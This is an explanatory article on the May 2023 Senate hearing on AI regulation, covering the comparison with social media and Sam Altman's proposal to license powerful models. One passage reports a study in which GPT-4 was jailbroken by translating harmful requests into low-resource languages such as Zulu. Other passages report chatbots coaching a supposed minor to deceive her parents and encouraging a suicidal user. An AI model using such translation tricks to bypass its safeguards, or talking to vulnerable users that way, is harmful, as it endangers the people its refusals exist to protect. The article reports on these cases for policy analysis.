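# The May 2023 Senate hearing on AI with Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus

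## How the hearing came about and how it was run

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate held a hearing on how the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Three witnesses testified: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of how the industry builds AI. All three asked for federal rules but disagreed about what the rules should be and whether a new agency should enforce them.

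The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing under the title "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, announced it as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI" (official printed record, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). A second hearing followed on 25 July (client note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *The Future is Here*, 2023) and another on 12 September (official record, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*). When Altman next testified to Congress, two years later, Fortune (2025) recalled that the May hearing had made him known around the world.

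### The six months before

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". It ran on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. A model with only that training can continue a passage fluently, but the most likely continuation of a question is often not a useful answer. OpenAI (2022) said it addressed this by having human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then rank alternative replies from the model by quality. The company used the rankings to train the model to give the kind of reply people preferred. OpenAI warned in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

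In March 2023 the company followed with GPT-4, a stronger model, which it sold to ChatGPT subscribers and software developers. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. Before the release, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk had tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still "hallucinated", the field's term for stating invented facts.

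On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The proposed pause did not cover other AI research. Marcus, who had signed the letter, told the senators that about 27,000 people had done so by the time of the hearing. Neither OpenAI nor IBM supported a pause.

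On 4 May, twelve days before the hearing, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met at the White House with Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google to discuss AI. President Biden stopped by. According to the White House (2023), they discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe, and how to secure them against attack. The chief executives committed only to "continue engaging with the Administration". IBM was not among the companies present. Altman was also meeting legislators privately, and Fortune (2023) reported that he had dinner with dozens of them the evening before he testified.

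### What a hearing can and cannot do

Congressional committees hold hearings to collect information, press people for answers in public and prepare for legislation. Witnesses before the Judiciary Committee testify under oath, and knowingly lying to Congress under oath is a crime. Their testimony goes into a public record. After the hearing, senators may send the witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, which the committee publishes with the answers.

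A hearing cannot make law, which requires both chambers of Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it (or Congress to override a veto). The subcommittee was not considering a bill on 16 May, although several senators brought up bills of their own. Testimony also does not bind a company to the policy its witness recommends, so an executive who recommends an agency in May is free to oppose one later. The oath applies to statements of fact, such as Altman's that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but much less to opinions about what Congress should do.

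### The senators and the witnesses

Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had been his state's attorney general for 20 years and a federal prosecutor, and he told the witnesses that most of his career had been in enforcement. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the panel. A ranking member does not share the chair, but Hawley's office presented him as co-chair in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). The two men did run the series as partners; Blumenthal told the room that they had agreed to hold more hearings.

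Altman led Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and a non-profit still governed it in 2023. OpenAI's income came from ChatGPT subscribers and from developers who paid to build products on its models. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and added the company's technology to its search engine, Bing.

Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, described IBM as a company that sold AI tools to businesses rather than consumers, for running supply chains, modernising electricity grids and catching fraud. A week before the hearing, IBM had announced watsonx, a new set of these tools. Montgomery co-chaired the company's internal AI Ethics Board, which reviews uses of the technology, and sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president.

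Marcus represented independent scientists rather than a company. At the time, these scientists had no right to examine a model before its maker released it. Marcus had founded two companies, one of which Uber bought, and he introduced himself as someone who "genuinely loves AI" but was increasingly worried about it.

### The morning of 16 May

The subcommittee met at 10 a.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. After a brief welcome, Blumenthal played a recording in which a voice like his own deplored what happens "when technology outpaces regulation". He then told the audience that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing. He had also asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and the reply cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. Blumenthal said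 he was troubled that the same tools could have produced a recording of him endorsing Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

The demonstration worked well as theatre but was narrow as evidence. It illustrated impersonation with tools that anyone could already use, while Altman would tell the senators later that morning that he wanted licences for far more capable systems still to come. Other senators had experimented too. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate it, and received four arguments for, four against and the advice that the decision rested with Congress.

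The opening statements were short. Blumenthal asked for transparency, limits on some uses and liability for companies whose systems cause harm. Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or the atom bomb. Richard Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, admitted that Congress was not designed for fast-moving technology and that the Senate in particular existed to slow things down. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's ranking member, gave up his turn because he wanted to hear the witnesses.

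The witnesses then took the oath and gave their statements, Altman first, Montgomery second and Marcus last. Senators questioned them in rounds of seven minutes each. Thirteen took part, in this order: Blumenthal, Hawley, Durbin, Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Graham, Chris Coons, John Kennedy, Mazie Hirono, Alex Padilla, Jon Ossoff, Cory Booker and Peter Welch. Durbin, Graham, Booker and Welch were not on the subcommittee, but its leaders had opened the session to the full committee. Nine of the thirteen were Democrats. Two Republican members of the subcommittee, Mike Lee and John Cornyn, did not attend.

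The Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing called "Artificial Intelligence in Government" the same morning, and Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023), another law firm's client note, covers both. Padilla belonged to both committees and went back and forth between the hearings. It was "AI day on The Hill", he said, "or at least in the Senate".

The seven-minute rounds of questions left little time for detailed answers. Coons asked whether giving a model a set of written principles would be more effective than training it on examples of harmful content. Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases models at all, and Coons had to bring him back to the question with two and a half minutes left. Graham spent only one minute on AI in warfare, asking whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said he thought "we shouldn't allow that" and, when asked again whether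 it could be done, said "Sure." Senators left some questions to be answered in writing. Kennedy wanted details of the safety tests Altman had in mind, and Blackburn told Altman to get back to her about a scheme for paying musicians.

After the first round, Blumenthal, Hawley and Booker asked further questions. Blumenthal observed that the session had hardly touched on market dominance or national security. Hawley pressed each witness on the six-month pause, then proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Booker returned to the power of a few large firms. Blumenthal left the record open for a week and closed the hearing at 12:54 p.m., nearly three hours after it began.

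### The printed record

The testimony is available in two versions. Hendrix (2023) published a rush version, *Transcript*, on the website Tech Policy Press the day of the hearing, and told readers in a note to check quotations against the video. It omits some short answers and in places merges two speakers' words, which matters in exchanges like Graham's, where a witness's whole answer can be one word. The official record, S. Hrg. 118-037, came out in 2024.

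The morning's proceedings fill only the first 56 pages of the hearing record. The witnesses' prepared statements and the questions for the record follow. Durbin and Blumenthal sent questions to all three witnesses, Kennedy to Altman and Marcus, and Thom Tillis, a Republican on the full committee who had not attended, to Altman alone. Montgomery (2023) returned IBM's answers on 5 June. Altman's answers came with a 60-page attachment.

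The rest of the volume consists of ten submissions from outsiders, which Blumenthal placed in the record. Three are from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. One of these, a report from April 2023, takes up more than 1,200 pages, most of the volume. Letters came from two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery and IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers. Letters also came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group; Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group; Stability AI, known for its image generator; and Ed Stackhouse, a member of the union for workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

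The tenth item is a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, dated the day before the hearing. The institute's open letter in March had called for a pause, but also for regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm. Many of these proposals came up again on 16 May, some of them from witnesses who rejected the pause.

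### What each witness proposed

Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. It would also require the models to meet safety tests, with independent experts checking the results. Montgomery proposed what IBM calls precision regulation, which would regulate particular uses of AI, more strictly where the risk is greater, rather than the technology itself. Marcus proposed a safety review before any system is released to the public on a very large scale, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Independent scientists would take part in the review, and he also wanted an agency that could recall products after release.

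## The comparison with social media and the harms senators asked about

The witnesses disagreed about what Congress should do, but most of the senators gave the same reason for acting. They said Congress had left social media alone, that children, voters and local newspapers had suffered as a result, and that this time it should write the rules early. That history also shaped their questions, which tended to be about harms they already knew from Facebook and Google and only sometimes about harms specific to AI that generates text.

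### Who made the comparison

According to the official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee, five of the thirteen senators (Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Coons and Booker) said outright that government had failed or blundered over social media and should not do so again with AI. Padilla, Ossoff and Welch drew narrower lessons from the same history. Blackburn came close to making the argument when she endorsed Durbin's warning about acting late, but her own example was Napster, the file-sharing service that cost musicians a great deal of money around 2000. Hawley and Klobuchar talked at length about the big platforms without making the argument, and Kennedy and Hirono did not make the comparison.

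Senators meant different things by the comparison with social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had faced the same choice then and "failed to seize that moment", and that the result was predators online and toxic content aimed at children. Durbin said the government had deliberately stayed out of the new industry's way and excused it from liability. He was referring to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Graham made the same point with a story about a mother who complains three times to a company that its app is being used to bully her child, hears nothing, and cannot sue after the child's suicide.

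The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If Blumenthal is right, Congress mainly needs to move faster. But the law Durbin and Graham regret is one that Congress passed early, eight years before Facebook existed.

Coons relied less on any resemblance between the technologies. He argued that Congress must not be as late as it had been with social media, because the consequences of generative AI, good and bad, would be greater "by orders of magnitude". Differences between a chatbot and a news feed don't weaken this argument, but it depends entirely on a forecast. Booker used the example of cars, which several federal agencies regulate, and called the lack of anything similar for social media destructive. Welch went furthest, calling for a standing commission to cover both social media and AI. After serving in both chambers, he had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology.

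The witnesses did not defend social media platforms. Marcus said the country had acted too slowly and that many bad decisions had become locked in. Altman replied "Me, either" when Durbin said he was not sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out.

### Elections and the contest for attention

Senator Josh Hawley's office put election integrity in the headline of its press release that day. His first question was about a new paper by Chu, Andreas, Ansolabehere and Roy, researchers at MIT and Google. They had further trained a language model on the news, television or radio that a group of people consumed, then compared its predictions with national surveys on COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions tracked the survey answers, and did so best for people who followed the news closely. Hawley asked what would happen when companies, campaigns or foreign governments used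 such predictions to tune messages that changed how people behave.

The paper supports only the first step of that worry, because estimating how a group will answer a survey is very different from changing one voter's mind. Altman did not raise this objection, and he listed the models' ability to persuade people individually among his "areas of greatest concern". He said people should know when they are talking to an AI. He also expected the public to adapt, as it had to doctored photographs after Photoshop appeared, though he thought the new problem would be like Photoshop "on steroids".

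Marcus supplied evidence for the second step. He pointed the senators to an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with help from a language model that the researchers had set to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards the model's side. The experiment did not show that the shift lasted or that it would carry over to a vote, but it supported Marcus's point that people may not notice the influence. He added that nobody has to intend it. A model's slant depends on its training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed for GPT-4.

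Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for election law, said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, the Atonement Lutheran Church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. ChatGPT drafted one that sent them to 1234 Elm Street, an address it had made up. Altman answered that OpenAI's models refuse some requests and that the company monitors use to catch people producing such tweets in bulk, even if a single one is harmless. Klobuchar replied that there would be other platforms. Her objection holds, since OpenAI can monitor only its own service and a person who wants to deceive voters can use another.

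People disagree about how much it matters that falsehoods have become easy to produce. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later in 2023 that the fears were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and that their effect is limited by how few people want or see them. On that view, the Elm Street tweet does little harm until an account with an audience posts it, and intervention should still target the social network. Hirono raised such a case, a viral picture of Donald Trump being arrested by New York police. Altman proposed that generated images carry a label wherever they appear.

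Hawley also said that social media platforms have vast amounts of personal data and make money by keeping people's attention. He worried that a model trained on that data could precisely predict what would hold a particular person's attention, such as Altman's or his own. Altman agreed that this should concern the senators and said other companies were probably doing it already. He said OpenAI had no reason to, because it did not sell advertising or build profiles of its users. It would even like people to use ChatGPT less, he said, because it was short of GPUs, the specialised chips that run its models. Marcus said finely targeted advertising would "definitely" come, and that OpenAI was now working for Microsoft, whose intentions he did not know.

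### Children, and languages other than English

Ossoff asked Altman about children's use of ChatGPT. Altman said that users had to be 18, or 13 with a parent's permission, and conceded that people get around such rules "all the time". OpenAI therefore left out some things it would have allowed if it knew that only adults were using ChatGPT. Ossoff was concerned about how the company made its money, because firms whose revenue depends on screen time design their products to maximise it for everyone, including children. He advised Altman to address the problem early or expect harsh treatment from the subcommittee.

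Durbin followed up in writing, citing figures showing that the time children spent on social media had risen by almost 60% between 2015 and 2021, to nearly three hours a day, and that 42% of teenagers reported persistent sadness or hopelessness by 2021. He asked what would stop AI from making this worse. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, repeated that OpenAI did not sell advertisements or try to maximise the time people spent with its products. He said that it screened users by age, closed accounts it found had been opened by children under 13, trained its models to refuse sexual content and content about suicide or self-harm, and scanned uploaded images for known child abuse material.

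Those measures address some of the fears that senators had drawn from social media. In his opening statement, Marcus had described a different kind of harm, which came from what chatbots themselves said to users. One chatbot, available to millions of children, had coached a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. Another had asked a user who later died by suicide why he had not done it sooner. Neither case involved a feed, an advertiser or a stranger on the other end, so a company could give up advertising altogether and still sell a product that talks to a child in this way. Families have since gone to court over this kind of harm.

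Padilla's concern about languages other than English got less attention than it deserved. He said that social media companies had invested too little in moderating non-English content, that many people in the United States prefer another language, and that most research on fairness in language models also dealt with English. Montgomery replied by describing IBM's work on bias, and he had to ask her again about language. Altman said that GPT-4, unlike OpenAI's earlier models, was good at many languages, and that the company had worked with the government of Iceland to include Icelandic.

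Padilla had asked about safeguards, but Altman answered about how well the model performs in a language. A model can perform well in a language without having reliable safeguards in it. In October 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% when the researchers could try several of the rarer languages for each request. It understood Zulu well enough to answer but had learned to refuse mostly in English, which was close to what Padilla had feared.

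### Musicians and local news

Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, raised the concerns of Nashville's music industry. OpenAI had released a music generator called Jukebox in 2020 that could imitate Garth Brooks, which suggested to her that the company had trained it on his songs. The weekend before the hearing, she had asked for a song that sounded like him and received what she called a different version of "Simple Man". She asked who owned the result, how the artist would be paid, and whether Altman would commit to training only on the work of artists who had consented.

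Altman did not make the commitment, but he said that creators "deserve control" over how others use their work and should benefit from it whatever the law requires. He said Jukebox was a research release that hardly anyone used. Blackburn suggested SoundExchange as a model, but Altman had not heard of it. The organisation collects royalties from digital radio services and passes them to performers and record companies.

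OpenAI stated its position more clearly in writing. In a June reply to Tillis, Altman wrote that OpenAI believed public policy should not limit who can learn from a work. The company was willing to let creators opt out, and he noted that website owners could already keep their pages out of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplied much of the training data. Blackburn had asked for consent, but under an opt-out the company may use a song unless the songwriter finds out and objects. Even then, the songwriter can do little about models that have already learned from it. When Blumenthal asked in writing how AI companies should compensate people for such work, Altman described talks with creators and content owners but no scheme for paying them.

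Klobuchar made a similar case for newspapers. She cited a Northwestern University forecast that a third of the newspapers in existence two decades earlier would be gone by 2025, and promoted her bill with Kennedy to let news organisations bargain collectively with Google and Facebook over payment. Altman hoped that OpenAI's tools would help newsrooms. He said that "round one of the internet" had not been great for them, but that GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, was a poor way to find recent news. His answer dealt with the older problem of platforms sitting between newspapers and their readers, while Klobuchar had moved on to whether a company should pay for articles it uses to build a model. Marcus added that machine-written sites would compete with local papers, and that NewsGuard, which rates news websites, had already found about 50 such sites.

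### "This is not social media"

Altman gave his fullest reply to the comparison in his exchange with Klobuchar. He said it was tempting to use the frame of social media, "but this is not social media", and the response would have to be different. He called ChatGPT a "single-player experience". One person uses it to produce a text, can check or change that text or ask for another, and must go elsewhere to spread it. He also told Hawley and Ossoff that OpenAI's business did not rely on advertising, so the company was not trying to keep people on the screen.

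The first reason is valid but limited. Much of the harm on social media happened between users, when strangers contacted children or false stories spread from one account to thousands, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no equivalent. The argument about money is weaker. A shortage of chips discourages heavy use only while the shortage lasts, and a subscription business also has an incentive to keep customers coming back. Altman told Booker that he "wouldn't say never" to advertising, and OpenAI has since introduced it in ChatGPT.

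Altman was right that AI differs from social media, but Marcus pointed out another difference that is a reason to hold Altman's industry to a stricter standard. When Graham asked the witnesses whether they wanted to repeat the mistake of shielding companies from lawsuits, Marcus said there was a "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". A social network passes on lies that its users write, but no user wrote the lie when, by Marcus's account, a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Graham had compared online platforms to the owner of a billboard, whom nobody can sue over slander that someone else puts up on it, but the maker of a chatbot is more like the person who wrote the slander.

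Other features, such as scale and secrecy, carry over fairly well. Marcus worried about products that reach 100 million people before any outsider has examined them. Klobuchar and Coons had been trying for some time, without success, to open the platforms' algorithms to researchers, and Marcus wanted the same access to training data. Chatbots may be harder to study in one respect, because researchers can collect public posts, while only the user and the company see a conversation.

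The concentration of control in a few companies is another parallel with social media. Booker was alarmed that so few companies already controlled so much of online life, and Altman agreed that only a small number would be able to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Altman saw some benefit in this because regulators would have fewer companies to watch. He also argued that thousands of businesses were building on OpenAI's models, which spread the technology widely. Booker had heard similar promises about earlier technologies and had seen them fail "time and time again".

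Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, made a fuller case for the comparison in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2024. They expected five harmful features of social media to recur in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Only virality depends on users reaching one another, while the rest follow from how companies make money and keep customers. If Sanders and Schneier are right, AI resembles social media mainly in how its companies do business, which Altman's description of ChatGPT as a tool for one person does not address.

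### Would earlier rules have helped?

The senators assumed that early rules for social media would have prevented its harms. Nobody at the hearing argued for this, and whether they were right seems to depend on the harm.

The bullied child Graham described is the easiest case. The company had promised in its terms of use to stop bullying, and the mother had reported the bullying to it. A legal duty to act on such complaints, or a right to sue over the broken promise, would have given the company a reason to answer her. Congress could have written either into law without special foresight.

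The decline in teenagers' mental health is a much harder case. Durbin's figures show social media use and unhappiness rising over the same years, which does not establish that one caused the other. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, although the committee did see potential for harm to some of them. It is hard to say what rule Congress should have written in 2008 when researchers still had not settled the question in 2023.

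A 1998 law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Many services responded by barring younger children in their terms of use, but many children lied about their age. OpenAI similarly sets a minimum age of 13, and Altman admitted that people get around it.

Local newspapers were losing classified advertising to free websites before Facebook was open to the public, so rules for social media would have come too late to prevent part of that loss. Napster fits the senators' account least well, because courts shut it down under existing copyright law in 2001, about two years after it started, and the record industry's sales kept falling for more than a decade.

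This suggests that early rules work best where the harm is already visible and a company has ignored it, and that they do much less when legislators have to guess how a product will change people. It is not a reason to wait. Several of the harms raised on 16 May were already visible, including the made-up polling place, the chatbot's advice to a supposed 13-year-old and the use of songs without permission. Blumenthal wanted Congress to act "before the threats and the risks become real", but it was already too late to do that for these harms.

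### What Congress has passed since

Congress has passed several narrow laws on online harms since the hearing. The REPORT Act of 2024, which Blackburn and Ossoff sponsored, requires online services to report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children, and to keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days. Another law that year stopped data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other designated adversaries. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Klobuchar and the Texas Republican Ted Cruz sponsored, became law in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

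The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal mentioned in his opening statement, had still not become law by early December 2026. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps in designing their products to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own package 267 to 117, without the duty of care (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). Blumenthal had already called the House's revised version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026).

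A Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal's bill on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It advanced four proposals that day, covering AI chatbots and addictive design, and several senators dismissed the House package as "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Two months later the two chambers had yet to agree, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Both parties and both chambers want a children's safety law, but they disagree about whether platforms should be held responsible for their design.

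Blackburn, Coons and Ossoff all complained at the hearing that the country had no national privacy law, and it still has no general one. House negotiators added provisions on privacy and data brokers to the children's package (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026), but the whole package is stalled. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

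Durbin began his opening statement in May 2023 by saying, with some pride, that the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children the week before. He said the issue had waited almost two decades. One of the bills was his own STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. It is still not law, but in July 2026 Hawley had it added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, expected a vote in the second week of December. Mullin's organisation, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the measure as a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging. Durbin, who retires in January, told a hearing in November that he wanted Congress to pass the defence bill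 before he left, in part because it would protect children.

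## OpenAI's proposal for an agency that licenses powerful models

A company can ordinarily release whatever software it likes, and a regulator or a court has to show afterwards that the company broke a law. Under licensing, the developer must first persuade the regulator to grant permission. That appealed to senators who thought Congress had acted too late on social media, and Graham and Welch were both enthusiastic about the idea. But Altman left most of the design to Congress and described the scheme differently to different senators.

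### How the licence would work

Altman described parts of the licensing proposal in answers to several senators, which appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, and other parts in writing. He never explained the whole proposal from start to finish.

Anyone who wanted to build a model above some threshold would have to apply for a licence. Altman told Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Presumably a business that builds a product on someone else's model would not need a licence.

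In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for requirements on both the "development and release" of powerful models. Taken literally, that means a developer would need permission twice, before training a model and before releasing it to the public. At the hearing he was less consistent. He told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment, but later told Hawley that it should have to pass safety standards "before training". Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a check before training can cover only the developer's plans, its security and the models it has already built.

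Altman also left open whether the agency would license companies or models. In his written answers of June 2023, he compared AI with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, all of which need licences. A bank needs a charter to operate but not approval for each loan, while a drug company needs approval for every new drug. Altman wrote that "licensees" might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt strong security, which sounds more like bank licensing. If so, OpenAI would still decide for itself whether each new model was safe enough, subject to rules about how it decided.

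To keep its licence, a developer would have to comply with safety standards, and outside experts would check that it did. The agency could withdraw the licence of a developer that didn't comply. Graham asked whether a company would behave better if it "could actually be taken out of business", and Altman said that this should clearly be within an agency's power. Nobody asked what would justify withdrawal, how quickly the agency could act, or whether the company could appeal.

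Withdrawing a model like GPT-4 from use is practical. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on its own computers and Microsoft's, so it could switch the model off. If a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, a regulator cannot get the copies back, though it can still punish the developer.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance (2025)* examined how licensing might fare in American courts and found that free-speech protections would not rule it out. Procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, would matter more. The paper concluded that the government has to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company that has spent heavily on a licensed model will probably claim such an interest, and a regulator that wants to withdraw the licence overnight will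 have to answer that claim.

### How Altman's wording changed

Altman described his proposal at least four times in five weeks.

| Occasion | What Altman asked for | New agency? | Power to withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony for 16 May | "licensing or registration requirements" above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Opening statement | "licensing and testing requirements" above a threshold of capabilities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
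| Answer to Kennedy | A licence for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | Yes | Yes |
| Written answers, 22 June | "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The written testimony proposed licensing or registration. A developer that registers a model tells the government about it but does not need the government's consent, so Congress could have met the request with a register and some incentives for compliance, without giving any official the power to stop a release. In his opening statement, Altman made the proposal firmer by replacing registration with testing, but he also said that the government "might" consider such rules, whereas the written testimony said that it "should consider" them.

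The strongest parts of what people now remember as Altman's proposal came from Senator Graham, a Republican, and Altman adopted them on the spot. Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, and Altman replied, "Yes. We've been calling for this. We think any", before Graham interrupted him. Graham then suggested an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about it. Graham also suggested that the agency should be able to take a licence away. When Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman's first was a new agency that could grant licences and take them away.

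Altman left them out of his written answers five weeks later. He now supported "the development of" registration, disclosure and licensing requirements for future models, and said questions remained about how to define those models and how to avoid burdening small firms. Neither Kennedy nor Durbin had asked in writing about an agency, so the omission is not quite a retreat. But he gave both senators identical paragraphs, so this was probably the company's considered position. It was closer to OpenAI's prepared testimony than to what Altman said under questioning.

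### Computation or capability

Ossoff said that a law has to define what it regulates, and he invited Altman to "take a stab at" a definition.

Altman suggested two ways to decide which models would need a licence. The easier was a compute threshold, which would require a licence for any model above a set amount of computation. He expected that amount to change, and to fall as researchers found more efficient ways to train models. He preferred a capability threshold, which would apply to any model that could do certain things, however its developer had trained it. He said this would be harder to set but more accurate.

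The attraction of computation is that a developer can work it out before training starts. For a language model, a common estimate is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Both are in the developer's plan. President Biden used a line of this kind in an executive order in October 2023, which told companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The order required reports and not licences, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

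Capabilities are harder to write into law. When Ossoff asked which ones he meant, Altman wanted to reply later in writing. Ossoff said he was only asking for an opinion, and Altman then gave as examples a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" what a person does or believes and a model that could help create new biological agents.

The biological example is reasonably clear, at least about what to fear, but the persuasion example is much less clear, and Altman did not suggest a way to measure persuasion. Read literally, his test would have required a licence for the model in the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, and for many others already on sale. A usable test would need a limit on how much a model can persuade people, a baseline for comparison, such as a newspaper column or a good salesman, and a minimum time that the effect must last.

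Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid a capability itself or only its use. Altman said both. He believed in "defense in depth", with limits on what a released model can do and further limits on what it actually does.

### A small dangerous model and a large harmless one

Suppose the legal limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and consider two imaginary models.

The small model has 20 billion parameters. Its developer trains it on 2 trillion tokens, including many virology papers and laboratory manuals. That takes 6 × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 1/400 of the limit. Suppose it can still guide a competent student through making a virus more contagious.

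The large model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, which took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its developer kept biology out of the training text, and it cannot help with viruses.

Under the compute threshold, the large model needs a licence and the small one does not. Altman's biological capability threshold gives the opposite result, which is the right one if the aim is to prevent a pandemic. But the agency can apply the compute threshold before training begins, using two numbers from the training plan. The capability threshold requires someone to test the finished model, and the small model's developer may not know it needs testing. A capability threshold can therefore control a model's release, but is poorly suited to controlling its training.

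Something close to the small model already existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had set a specialised drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Making a weapon from these predictions would take further skill and equipment. A licence for the most powerful models would not have covered the system, because it was a narrow tool and not a giant general-purpose model. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left such systems out of their own proposal. They thought more targeted laws suited these systems better, since anyone who builds a tool to find poisons can foresee the harm.

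The agency could combine the two thresholds, using a computation threshold to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which of them need a licence. A large harmless model would then need no licence after its test, but a small dangerous one would still go untested and unlicensed.

### Which models Altman left out

Hirono said she could not envision a licensing scheme that would "pretty much regulate the vastness of this game-changing tool". When Altman suggested labels for images like the fake one of Donald Trump's arrest, she replied that Congress did not need a licensing scheme for that.

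Altman agreed with her. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as developers approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and he was not sure how long that would take.

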